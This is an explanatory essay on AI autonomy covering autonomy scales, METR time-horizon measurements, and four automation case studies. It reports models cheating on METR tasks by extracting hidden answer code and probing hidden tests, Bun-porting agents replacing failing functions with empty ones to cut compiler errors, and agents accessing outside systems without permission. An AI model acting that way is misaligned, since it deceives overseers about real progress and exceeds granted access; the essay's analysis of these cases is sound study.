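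Harari is closer to Ellul than his remarks about knives suggest. The main argument of *Nexus* is that people gain power by cooperating in huge networks, but the way they build these networks leads them to use that power unwisely. He even says that powerful inventions with unintended consequences began with religion. If he is right, it is misleading to say that humans simply kept making the decisions about earlier inventions, because they made many of them only in the sense that they made the decision to move the shops.

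### Six proposed marks of novelty

Writers who think AI is a new kind of technology usually point to one of six features. On a given feature, AI differs from an earlier technology in degree if the earlier one had some of that feature, and in kind if it had none.

#### It decides

In 1943 the German navy introduced a torpedo that steered towards the noise of ships' propellers. A submarine's crew decided when to fire, but the torpedo's course, and sometimes the ship it hit, depended on the noise it picked up on the way. Crews had orders to dive and keep quiet after firing in case it turned towards their own submarine. This weapon came fairly close to deciding whom to kill, which Harari writes that bombs don't do.

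A coding agent has far more options than a torpedo and uses far more information to choose among them, but this is a difference of degree. AI would differ in kind if it chose its own goals, and the examples of mortgages and job applications don't show that it does.

#### It invents

In *Artificial Intelligence*, a guest post for a bookseller, Harari contrasts AI with the printing press, which could copy the Bible but couldn't write a new commentary on it, and with gramophones, which play music but can't compose it. The Componium, a mechanical organ that Dietrich Winkel built in 1821, is a closer precedent because it varied a tune by itself. While one of its two barrels played two bars, the other could shift at random to a different version of the next two. Nobody had written most of the resulting combinations, although a person had written every fragment.

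In 2006 NASA launched small satellites with an antenna that looked like a bent paper clip. A program had designed it by varying shapes at random, keeping those that did best in simulations, and varying them again. The program could design only antennas, and people had to specify what made an antenna good. Current AI can produce new things in many fields, sometimes from a much vaguer description of what people want. The difference is again one of degree, though it is enormous between the Componium and a language model.

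#### Its behaviour is learned and not written

The nearest precedent is Samuel's checkers program. In 1959 he reported that after eight to ten hours of machine time, it could learn to play better than he did. Samuel gave it the rules and a list of features that might matter, such as the number of pieces on each side, and the program worked out how much weight each feature should have. A modern neural network also finds the features itself, so people have even less to write.

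This differs in kind from a machine that follows written rules, as in Vacura's scheme. But the boundary dates from the 1950s at the latest. It also doesn't separate things that act from things that don't, because a network that only sorts photographs of cats and dogs is on the same side as a coding agent.

#### It is general

Unlike a washing machine, a computer can do almost anything that someone can write a program for. General-purpose computers have existed since the 1940s. A language model runs on one, so in principle it can't compute anything that the early ones couldn't.

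Giving a computer a new task now takes less work than it used to. Early programmers wrote out each step in numerical codes. In the 1950s compilers let them use something closer to algebra, and people called this "automatic programming". Spreadsheets later let accountants do many jobs without a programmer. Now a user can type a request in an ordinary sentence. This continues a long trend, so it is a difference of degree. It still matters for control because nobody has to think through a task in detail before the machine starts on it.

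#### It uses language

Harari gives the most weight to AI's mastery of language. In March 2023, he and his co-writers argued that this mastery lets AI "hack and manipulate the operating system of civilization", as Fortune (2023) reported. At Davos, he said that until a few years ago only humans could use words, according to Digital Watch's transcript. Laws, contracts and scriptures consist of words, so he thinks a machine that masters words could take over all of them.

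The method is older than he suggests. In 1948 the mathematician Claude Shannon produced strings of English by choosing each word according to how often it follows the previous one. The results sounded like English for a few words at a time but made no sense. A language model does much the same, but bases each choice on a long stretch of text instead of one word, so the way it produces text differs from Shannon's only in degree.

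The difference in what people can do with the result looks more like a difference in kind. Nobody could have used Shannon's strings to settle a contract or instruct a bank. Until recently, a clerk or a programmer had to turn an ordinary written request into something a machine could carry out, unless someone had prepared for that type of request beforehand. A language model in a harness can make this person unnecessary. Of the six marks, this one supports Harari's claim the most, though it is better evidence about what machines can reach than about whether they act.

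#### It helps to build its successors

Harari writes that AI can make more powerful AI, whereas "nukes cannot invent more powerful nukes". In *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, an interview about *Nexus*, he adds that AI may eventually decide which new AIs to develop.

In 1965, the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. He reasoned that since designing machines is one of these activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design one better still. Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make.

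The conclusion needs another premise, about how quickly the work gets harder, which Good's definition doesn't supply. Suppose that each generation of machines designs twice as fast as the last, and that each generation takes *k* times as much work to design as the one before. If the first design takes a year, the *n*th takes (*k*/2)^(*n*−1) years. When *k* is 1, the second takes six months and the third takes three, so in theory any number of generations fits into two years. When *k* is 3, the second takes eighteen months and the third takes twenty-seven, so progress slows down even though every machine is better than the one that designed it.

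Machines have long helped to make better machines. Nineteenth-century workshops used lathes to cut accurate screws, then used the screws to build more accurate lathes. For decades, engineers have designed computer chips with software that runs on earlier chips. AI companies now use their models to write code for later models. This is a difference of degree as long as people choose what to build and check whether it works. It would become a difference of kind if the whole cycle ran without people, because people still had to design each new lathe.

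Good wrote that the machine would be the last invention people need to make only if it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. People who quote him often leave out this condition.

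## How much do present systems do without people?

Researchers have tried to measure how much people still do when AI systems work for them. Some grade how closely a person is involved in what a system does, and others test how difficult a task the system can finish. The difficulty tests do not measure how long a system can be left alone, though news reports often quote them as if they did.

### Grading by the task

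Engineers graded automation long before language models existed. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice back to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea machines remotely. The best-known scale today is the Society of Automotive Engineers' scale for cars. At level 0 a person does all the driving. At level 2 the car combines several automated functions, but the driver has to stay engaged. At level 4 the car drives itself under specific conditions, and at level 5 it drives itself everywhere.

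Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, adapted this scale to AI agents in general. An A.0 system can act only as its principal (the person or people it works for) dictates. An A.1 system automates a single task. An A.2 system automates a range of tasks while the principal stays ready to take over. An A.3 system does most tasks independently but relies on the principal for critical decisions. An A.4 system does all tasks independently in certain circumstances, and an A.5 system does everything without oversight. They rated ChatGPT-3.5 at A.2, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with access to tools at A.3, and Waymo's driverless cars at A.4.

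The scale suits cars better than agents. "All tasks" has a clear meaning for a car, because its only job is to drive. A general-purpose agent has no fixed list of tasks, so nobody can say when it does most of them. The levels also combine how many tasks a system does with how little supervision it gets. A thermostat does only one task, which would put it at A.1, but it runs without supervision, which would put it at A.5. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel already have a separate scale for generality, so they could remove the number of tasks from this one.

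### Grading by the user's role

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, ask instead what is left for the user to do. They imagine a user asking an agent for help understanding how generative AI has affected the American economy since 2022. The agent's makers could build it to handle this request at any of five levels of autonomy, with the same model, tools and computer at each.

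| User's role | What happens | How the user can intervene |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The user plans and does the research. The agent suggests search terms and summarises pages on request. | The user directs everything. |
| 2. Collaborator | They agree on a plan and divide the work. The agent might read reports while the user analyses data. | The user can edit the plan or take over the agent's part. |
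| 3. Consultant | The agent plans and does the research, and asks the user which areas to explore further. | The user can comment, pause the work or request changes, but may be unable to take over. |
| 4. Approver | The agent works alone until it needs a password or reaches a step that requires approval. | The user can say yes or no, or supply what is missing. |
| 5. Observer | The agent produces the whole report and works around every obstacle. | The user can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch. |

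Feng and colleagues conclude that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if its makers require it to consult the user before each action, while a program that can only call a calculator has a lot of autonomy if it runs all day without supervision.

In their scheme, the user can also be another AI agent. If one agent directs another and approves each of its steps, the second agent is at level 1, even though no person has taken part. A low level therefore shows that an agent depends on its user, but one has to look further up the chain of users to find out whether it depends on people.

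### Capability and design

Lassiter and Bent point out in their compendium that most attempts to measure autonomy still rely on capability benchmarks, which are sets of test tasks with scored results. They include Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale among these, which is slightly unfair because Kasirzadeh and Gabriel assigned their ratings by judgment. Their levels do, however, describe what a system *can* do. A scale from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, is closer to Feng's. Its lowest grade is for systems that only recommend, and the other three are for systems with a person in, on or out of the loop.

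The compendium also lists a more direct measure, the human intervention rate. One version is the share of jobs in which a person had to step in. Another divides the number of interventions by the number of steps, so 30 interventions in 6,000 steps give a rate of 0.5 percent. But the rate is also low when nobody is watching, so a rate of zero does not show that the agent made no mistakes.

Feng and colleagues propose an "assisted evaluation", which assigns an agent a level based on the least help it needs to pass a set of tasks. The tester sets a pass mark and first lets the agent try the tasks with no user. If it passes, it is at level 5. If it fails, a standby user approves or rejects its actions, as at level 4, and then gives more help in each later round until the agent passes.

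This test would correctly give a low level to an agent that waits for permission, because it would never finish the round without a user. But the test might put an agent that never asks for anything and often fails at level 3, because it needs advice to pass. In practice that agent runs with nobody involved, which is level 5 by definition. The test measures how much help an agent needs, while the definition is about how much human involvement the agent's makers designed in. An agent that needs help and doesn't ask for it is probably the one people should worry about most, and the test would make it look less autonomous than it is.

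### How METR measures a time horizon

The most widely quoted figure for AI agents is the time horizon, which the nonprofit METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it completes in 50% of attempts. Task length here means how long the task takes a skilled person, not the model.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR tests AI agents on over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays professionals to do most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. It then runs each agent six times on each task and fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the task's length. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*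 adds that the curve uses the logarithm of the length, so going from one hour to two counts the same as going from two to four.

If *h* is the 50% horizon and *t* is the length of a task, the curve has the form

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *p* is the chance of success and *b* determines how quickly it falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, *p* is one half.

METR first estimated that GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to a LessWrong post from the time, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). These two figures make *b* about 0.8. By the same curve, GPT-5 would complete an eight-hour task a little more than a quarter of the time, and its 99% horizon would be about half a minute. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them accurately would require many more tasks, and very short ones. The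 half-minute figure is therefore only an illustration, but someone who wants to leave an agent alone with a live database would care more about the 99% horizon than the 50% one.

The 50% figure is also an average, and success rates vary widely from task to task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who knew which tasks it could do reliably could safely delegate some long ones, but should still do some short ones themselves.

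### From one hour to a working week

In METR's table of January 2026, the 50% horizon was 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released that November. METR later measured about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which it tested in March 2026. The horizon therefore doubled at least four times in little more than a year.

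The 80% horizons are much shorter. On METR's original set of tasks, OpenAI's o3 had a 50% horizon of 92 minutes and an 80% horizon of 20 minutes. Opus 4.5 had horizons of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%. From o3 to Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon tripled while the 80% horizon grew by about a third. METR considers the long-run trends at the two levels very similar, so this difference may be peculiar to these two models. Even so, the choice of success rate can strongly affect how fast progress appears to be.

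The estimates are also imprecise. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Its estimate of GPT-5's horizon rose from 137 to 214 minutes when it enlarged its set of tasks. In March 2026 METR corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered the estimates for recent models by up to a fifth.

METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it used for Mythos Preview. Estimating the task length at which a model fails half the time requires seeing it fail on enough tasks. If the model completes nearly all of them, the estimate lies beyond the longest tasks, and a few lucky or unlucky runs can change it by many hours.

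Cheating also makes the horizon hard to measure. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than with any other public model it had run in the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In another, it added code to its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. The estimated horizon varied widely depending on how METR detected and treated such runs.

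In November, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It adds much longer tasks, according to Faisal (2026) in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. Faisal, who relies partly on reporting by The Information, writes that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The models still did worse than people on work that requires judgment and has no answer a computer can check.

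### How long agents actually run

METR explains in its FAQ that a horizon of 16 hours doesn't mean an agent works alone for 16 hours, and that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. A model with a long horizon could finish everything in minutes, and one that runs all night without making progress could have a short horizon.

Anthropic's February 2026 study of Claude Code measured how long each turn lasted, from the user's message until the agent stopped. The median turn took about 45 seconds. The longest turns, about one in a thousand, lasted more than 45 minutes in January 2026, up from less than 25 minutes the previous October. The increase was smooth, without jumps when Anthropic released new models. Anthropic inferred that better models weren't the only cause, and that its models could work with more autonomy than users gave them.

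The same study found that experienced users approve fewer actions individually and interrupt more often. New users let the agent run without approving each action in about a fifth of their sessions, while very experienced users did so in more than two fifths. Interruptions rose with experience from about 5 percent of turns to about 9 percent. Experienced users may have become better at noticing trouble, or they may have been giving the agent harder jobs.

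### When the job is AI research

OpenAI's records of its own research show a much shorter horizon than METR's tests. Its coding agents now complete 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 percent. If the latest models' horizon is a working week on METR's tasks but only about three hours on OpenAI's, the first is more than ten times as long as the second.

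The technology writer Ramez Naam considers this a reason to distrust METR's famous chart. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he argues that a benchmark has to use tasks that a computer can mark as passed or failed, and that these tend to be tidier than real work. He also says the gap is widening, since OpenAI's in-house horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

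METR agrees with much of the point about tidiness. It describes its tasks as cleaner than real work and says agents do substantially worse when people judge their results as a whole. It also notes that its professionals start with no knowledge of the project, so a "two-hour" task may take less time for someone who already knows the code.

Naam's claim about slower growth is less secure, because OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models improved. If they now delegate harder tasks, the success rate will understate the progress. Naam's criticism is strongest against using METR's figure to estimate how much of a laboratory's work could continue without its staff.

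The type of work matters at least as much as its length. OpenAI's agents succeeded in 79 percent of cases when monitoring model training, 72 percent when answering technical questions, and only 25 percent when writing code for the systems that run finished models.

#### Success with help

A task can count as successful even if a person had to help. In September 2026, Help Net Security reported OpenAI's finding that more than half of its agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed human intervention. It is unclear whether the later figure of 35 percent includes such tasks. If it does, and the September proportion still held, agents finished fewer than 18 percent of tasks of this length without help. If it doesn't, the agents are considerably more independent than they were in September.

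People at OpenAI can't be watching most of what the agents do. iXBT reports that agents now do 5.7 eight-hour days of work for each day a researcher works, up from half a day. By mid-October, more than two thirds of the researchers were running at least four agents at once. Even a researcher who did nothing but supervise would have about ten minutes for each hour of an agent's work.

According to an index Anthropic created, Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. People still supervised this work. Anthropic notes that it used its own models to make the ratings, so the index relies on Claude to classify its own work. A constant bias wouldn't produce such a steep rise, but newer models might rate the same work differently from older ones. An outside team could check this by rating a random sample of the projects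 by hand.

#### Faster isn't the same as alone

METR has also investigated how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. In its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) asked whether the model would "dramatically" accelerate that research. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, though METR approved the final text. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a longer investigation then found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought most of the acceleration was probably due to AI. Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check how long this could continue.

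Doubling the speed of research is a very large effect, but it doesn't show how independently the systems work. A builder with a nail gun may finish a roof in half the time and still place every nail. Judging autonomy would require knowing what happened to the research when the researchers were away.

Kirgis and colleagues came closer to testing this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers ended similarly. Two papers is a very small sample, and the original authors may have favoured their own approach. Still, the study separates carrying out the work from producing something an expert would accept as research, which benchmark scores usually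 combine.

OpenAI's researchers described a similar division. They said people had supplied most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, although some specialists in the early stage of training had developed ideas with the coding agent. They also thought people were still better at choosing which directions to pursue, though one of them wasn't at all sure this would last.

### Whose goals do the numbers measure?

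Present agents have operational autonomy. On well-specified software tasks, they can do in one run what takes a skilled person days. How much autonomy they have in practice depends on the model, the product's settings and the user's habits.

A system is autonomous in the strong sense if it sets its own goals, and a time horizon doesn't measure that. METR chooses each task and decides what counts as success. An agent that found the task pointless and did something more worthwhile would fail, so strong autonomy could make a model's horizon shorter.

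The scales based on the user's role have the same limit. Even at Feng's level 5, someone asked for the report on the economy, and the agent only decides how to produce it. Wissuchek and Zschech (2025), in *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems*, give the example of managing a meeting. An agent might schedule the participants, set the agenda and write up the discussion, but it doesn't call a meeting to raise something of its own.

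Kasirzadeh and Gabriel put systems that generate their own goals at the top level of a separate scale, which measures goal complexity. None of the systems they rated reached that level. Their description of it also includes interpreting vague instructions, which coding agents do every day without setting their own goals.

When GPT-5.6 Sol cheated, it found a forbidden way to get the good score that the test rewarded, though nobody at METR wanted it to steal the answers. This resembles Wiener's bottle factory, where the owner's instructions were the problem, more than it resembles a machine with purposes of its own. Stronger evidence of such purposes would be a system that pursued the same unrequested aim across many unrelated tasks, including tasks where doing so lowered its score.

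## What has happened when machines used other machines?

Outside tests like METR's, one machine's output often goes straight into another machine, and people learn the result later. This section covers four such cases: a stock market crash, a broker's runaway orders, a power cut that stranded driverless taxis, and the rewriting of a large program by coding agents. All four include what Floridi calls third-order technology, where technology uses technology on other technology. Useful questions for each case are who set the goal, what the machine acted on, how fast it worked, who noticed trouble, who or what stopped it, and who repaired the result.

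### The crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share indices were already down more than 4 percent when they fell another 5 to 6 percent within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. The staffs of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) spent months studying the trading records, and their *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) traces the fall to one large sale. An investment firm wanted protection against a drop in shares it owned, so it set out to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-Mini is a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies.

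WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* points out that the firm could have sold the contracts in one block or had a person manage the sale. Instead it used a program that sold at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. In an earlier sale, the firm had traded partly by hand and partly with programs that factored in price and time, and it took more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts. This time the program sold that many in about twenty minutes.

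The 9 percent setting makes sense if high volume means that many people want to buy. That afternoon, much of the volume came from high-frequency traders, whose programs bought contracts and quickly resold them, often to each other. Suppose 10,000 contracts change hands in one minute, so the program sells 900 in the next. If the fast traders then pass the same contracts back and forth until volume reaches 50,000, the program sells 4,500, even though no new buyers want to keep the contracts. The price could collapse without any of these programs malfunctioning.

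At 2:45:28 p.m., when orders to buy E-Minis had shrunk to less than 1 percent of their level at the start of the day, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise. The exchange's owner, CME Group (2010), credits the pause with "ultimately leading to the market rally". CME Group has an interest in crediting its own safeguard, but SEC (2010) slides from that May also date the rebound from the pause. A person can barely read a message in five seconds, so programs probably placed many of the new orders too.

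The pause covered only the E-Mini. Some individual shares kept falling for several minutes, and a few sold for a penny. Many firms' trading systems had shut down automatically so that staff could check the market before trading again. Some firms went back to trading by hand, but their staff could keep up with only a small number of shares. After the market closed, the exchanges and the brokers' self-regulatory body, FINRA, agreed to cancel more than 20,000 trades made at prices more than 60 percent above or below those of a few moments earlier.

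The regulators' explanation may be incomplete. In 2015, American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with contributing to the crash. They said he had used a program to place large sell orders that he meant to cancel. People still disagree about how much his orders contributed, but if they did, a person had again chosen the goal.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. On 1 August 2012, its software made trades over about 45 minutes that cost the firm more than $460 million. The fullest account is the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order that Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

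The software at fault was a router, which split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to the exchanges. Knight had written new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that started that morning. A technician copied the code to seven of the router's eight servers but missed the last. That server still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on.

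Power Peg originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when an order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counting to another part of the program and didn't test Power Peg again. So when customers' orders reached the eighth server in 2012, the old function kept sending orders to the exchanges even after the customers' orders were complete. From 212 small customer orders it produced more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, an average of about 19,000 trades per order and 1,500 a second.

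Knight had warnings before any of this happened. From about 8:01 a.m., an hour and a half before the market opened, one of its systems sent staff 97 automatic e-mails containing the words "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. When the market opened, senior staff noticed a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but no software connected that limit to the router, so the orders continued. The monitoring screen didn't show the limits, and it fell behind when trading was heavy.

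The technology staff then made things worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which made those servers run Power Peg too. The attempt was understandable, since the trouble had started on the new code's first day. Knight had no written guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market, so its staff looked for the cause while the system was still trading.

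By the time Knight stopped the orders, it had accidentally bought about $3.5 billion of shares and sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. To repair the damage, it mostly had to get out of these positions at a loss. Other investors had also traded at distorted prices, and some benefited. Knight later paid $12 million to settle what the SEC (2013) described as its first case under a rule requiring brokers to control the risks of their market access.

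Knight had already set some strategies in one of its trading groups to shut down automatically when their losses passed a limit, but it had not done the same for the router.

### Waymo in the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo runs driverless taxis there. Passengers choose the destinations, and Waymo's software controls the cars. The software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car also requests confirmation from a remote staff member before it goes. That person advises but doesn't take control of the car, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

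The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But the power cut caused "a concentrated spike" in the cars' requests for confirmation, and staff couldn't answer them all promptly. Some cars blocked already congested streets while they waited for an answer.

In a January filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) gave a more detailed account. The first signals went dark at about noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable problems with them. At about 5 p.m. the number of requests rose far above normal, and at about 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended its service. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area. They recorded 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the regulator's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. In more than 96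 percent of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself, and people had to move the car in the rest. Waymo adds that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic, so the total overstates the effect of the dark signals.

Waymo has about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, according to the local news site The Voice of San Francisco. Such a team works well when cars need help at different times, but in a power cut many cars send the same question at once. A modest shortage of staff can then cause long delays if it lasts. Suppose ten assistants are free, each answer takes a minute, and twelve requests arrive every minute. The queue grows by two cars a minute, so after half an hour 60 cars are waiting, and the next car to send a request will wait six minutes.

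San Francisco's dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and once waited 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Mayor Daniel Lurie said that after hearing that cars were blocking emergency vehicles, he phoned Waymo's chief executive to ask for the cars to be taken off the road, and that the company complied. Waymo presents the suspension as its own response to conditions in the city, and both accounts may be true.

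Waymo has since introduced an automatic alert for sudden increases in its cars' requests about dark traffic signals. The company can also mark an area as having a power cut, so that cars there ask for confirmation less often. The cars had crossed thousands of dark signals by then, so relying on them more at such junctions seems reasonable. It is less clear how much these changes would help in a worse emergency. Philip Koopman, a computer engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should demand proof that the company could handle an earthquake. A commentary from Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford's law school, points out that the cars couldn't have received remote help if the power cut had also taken down all wireless links.

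### Bun, from Zig to Rust in eleven days

Bun is a program for running and testing JavaScript software. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote the first version in the language Zig, which leaves programmers to release memory by hand. If they forget, the program can slowly fill the computer's memory, and if they release the same memory twice, it may crash. Rust, another language, does much of this work automatically, and its compiler rejects many of the remaining mistakes. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how he had Anthropic's Claude translate all 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust in May 2026. Anthropic had bought Bun the previous December and employs Sumner, so he isn't a neutral witness.

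Sumner set the goal of translating the program from Zig to Rust. He first spent about three hours working out with Claude how each kind of Zig code should look in Rust, and the result became a written guide. He tried the procedure on three files before starting on all 1,448. Then he ran about 50 workflows, most with the same basic loop. One copy of Claude wrote or repaired some code, two others looked for reasons it was wrong, and another applied the corrections. At the peak, 64 copies were working at once.

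The agents worked on source code and got feedback from other programs. Once they had translated everything, the compiler listed about 16,000 errors, which they divided up and worked through. They then moved on to Bun's own tests, and in two days the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23.

Sumner had to step in several times. About two minutes into the full translation, agents sharing a folder began to interfere with each other's unfinished work, and he had the instructions changed to forbid the commands responsible. Later he asked for code that would compile, and agents reduced the number of errors by replacing functions that had errors with empty ones that did nothing. He told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

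Sumner merged the new code on 14 May, after the tests passed on every platform and he checked that they were really running. The work took 11 days, 6,778 commits (saved sets of changes) and about $165,000 of computing at Anthropic's list prices. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year. This is a guess, and he has a stake in the answer, but a year doesn't sound too long for half a million lines of code.

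The translation also broke 19 things, all of which the team has since fixed. In one case, the Zig code did some necessary work inside a check meant to catch programming mistakes. Zig ran that check in every version of the program, but Rust leaves the equivalent check out of the version users get, so that version skipped the work. The Zig and Rust lines looked almost identical, and neither the tests nor the AI reviewers caught the mistake.

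The agents rewrote part of the software that now runs them. Claude Code, the harness in which they ran, runs on Bun, and Sumner says it has used the Rust version since June. The programmer Simon Willison found that his own copy of Claude Code contained a Bun version number newer than any official release, which he calls convincing evidence (Willison 2026).

### The four cases compared

| | 2010 crash | Knight Capital | Waymo | Bun |
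|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who set the goal? | An investment firm | Knight and its customers | Passengers and Waymo | Sumner |
| What did the machine act on? | A futures market full of other programs | Stock exchanges | Cars on public streets | Source code |
| How fast? | 75,000 contracts in about 20 minutes | About 1,500 trades a second | Service suspended about 55 minutes after requests surged | Up to 695 commits an hour |
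| Who noticed trouble? | An automatic safeguard, and traders | Senior staff, at the opening | Waymo and city officials | The compiler, the tests, AI reviewers and Sumner |
| Who or what stopped it? | A five-second automatic pause halted the futures' fall | Knight, after about 45 minutes | Waymo, at the mayor's request by his account | Sumner, by changing the instructions |
| Who repaired the result? | Exchanges and FINRA cancelled trades | Knight, at a loss | Waymo staff and some first responders | Agents and the Bun team |

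### Which of these needed AI?

Both stock market cases involved ordinary programs rather than modern AI. One followed a simple rule, to sell 9 percent of the last minute's volume, and the other, Power Peg, was code that had been out of use for nine years. Their speed and connection to other machines were enough to cause trouble, and both cases support Wiener's warning about machines that work too fast for people to correct.

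Waymo's case is mixed evidence that AI is a new kind of technology. A car needs learned perception to get through San Francisco traffic, because nobody can write down in advance what every cyclist and delivery van will look like. But the backlog arose because people had made the cars wait for confirmation and too few staff were available to give it. A simpler machine with the same rule would have waited too, and the same kind of queue can form on a bank's telephone line when its payment system fails.

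The Bun port is the only one of the four that needed a general learned system, and even part of that job had been automated before. In 2015 the makers of the programming language Go moved their compiler from C to Go, mostly with a program they had written that could do only that translation. In the Bun port, Claude helped to write the translation guide, applied it, interpreted the compiler's error messages and worked out why tests failed, all under Sumner's direction in ordinary English. Sumner still needed a lot of conventional automation, including the compiler, the tests and limits on each process's memory use.

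General-purpose agents can also fail in a way that Go's translator could hardly have. An agent told to reduce errors can empty the functions that contain them, because its instructions leave the method open. A fixed translator can produce bad code, but it wouldn't take this shortcut unless someone had written a rule for it. In 2026, agents from several developers also accessed outside systems without permission during tests.

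### Where the people were

In all four cases, nobody approved each step. In the 2010 crash, the important human decision came before the sale started, when someone chose a program that ignored price. A person watching the sale could have helped only by cancelling it within a few minutes, while the price was falling in a market that had been nervous all day. Setting a minimum price in the program beforehand would not have required such a quick decision.

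Knight's people were absent at a different point. The SEC thinks that a written rule requiring a second technician to check the copying could have prevented the whole event. That check would have taken place days before the market opened, with no time pressure. During the 45 minutes themselves, Knight had plenty of people trying to help, but they didn't know where the orders were coming from. (Why people often fail as supervisors of automatic systems is a subject for the next section.)

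Knight had a chance to learn this in October 2011, when one of its trading desks kept using test data after a weekend exercise and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm changed the system involved and added an item to a checklist, but didn't ask whether its other systems could also send bad orders.

Waymo's cars have no driver, but they still rely on people, some of whom are not on Waymo's payroll and never agreed to the work. A remote assistant may be on another continent, and a firefighter may have to move a car that is in the way. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that officials at a hearing in March 2026 showed video of fire engines and buses stuck behind the taxis. According to the city's transportation authority, SFCTA, the city and Waymo agreed that removing disabled driverless cars depends too much on first responders.

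Sumner followed the work most closely, though he no longer did most of it himself. He spent most of the 11 days reading the workflows' output and correcting the procedure when he saw a problem. He also compared much of the new code with the old. But he can't have checked every line before merging. The agents made 306 commits between two and three o'clock one morning, and the final change added 1,009,272 lines, which would take four weeks to read at one line a second for ten hours a day.

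He could work this way largely because Bun already had a test suite with more than a million checks, written in a language that didn't depend on Zig. Those tests defined "the same program" in far more detail than any instruction he could have typed. Someone who wanted a program with no earlier version to compare it with would first have to decide what it should do and how to test it.

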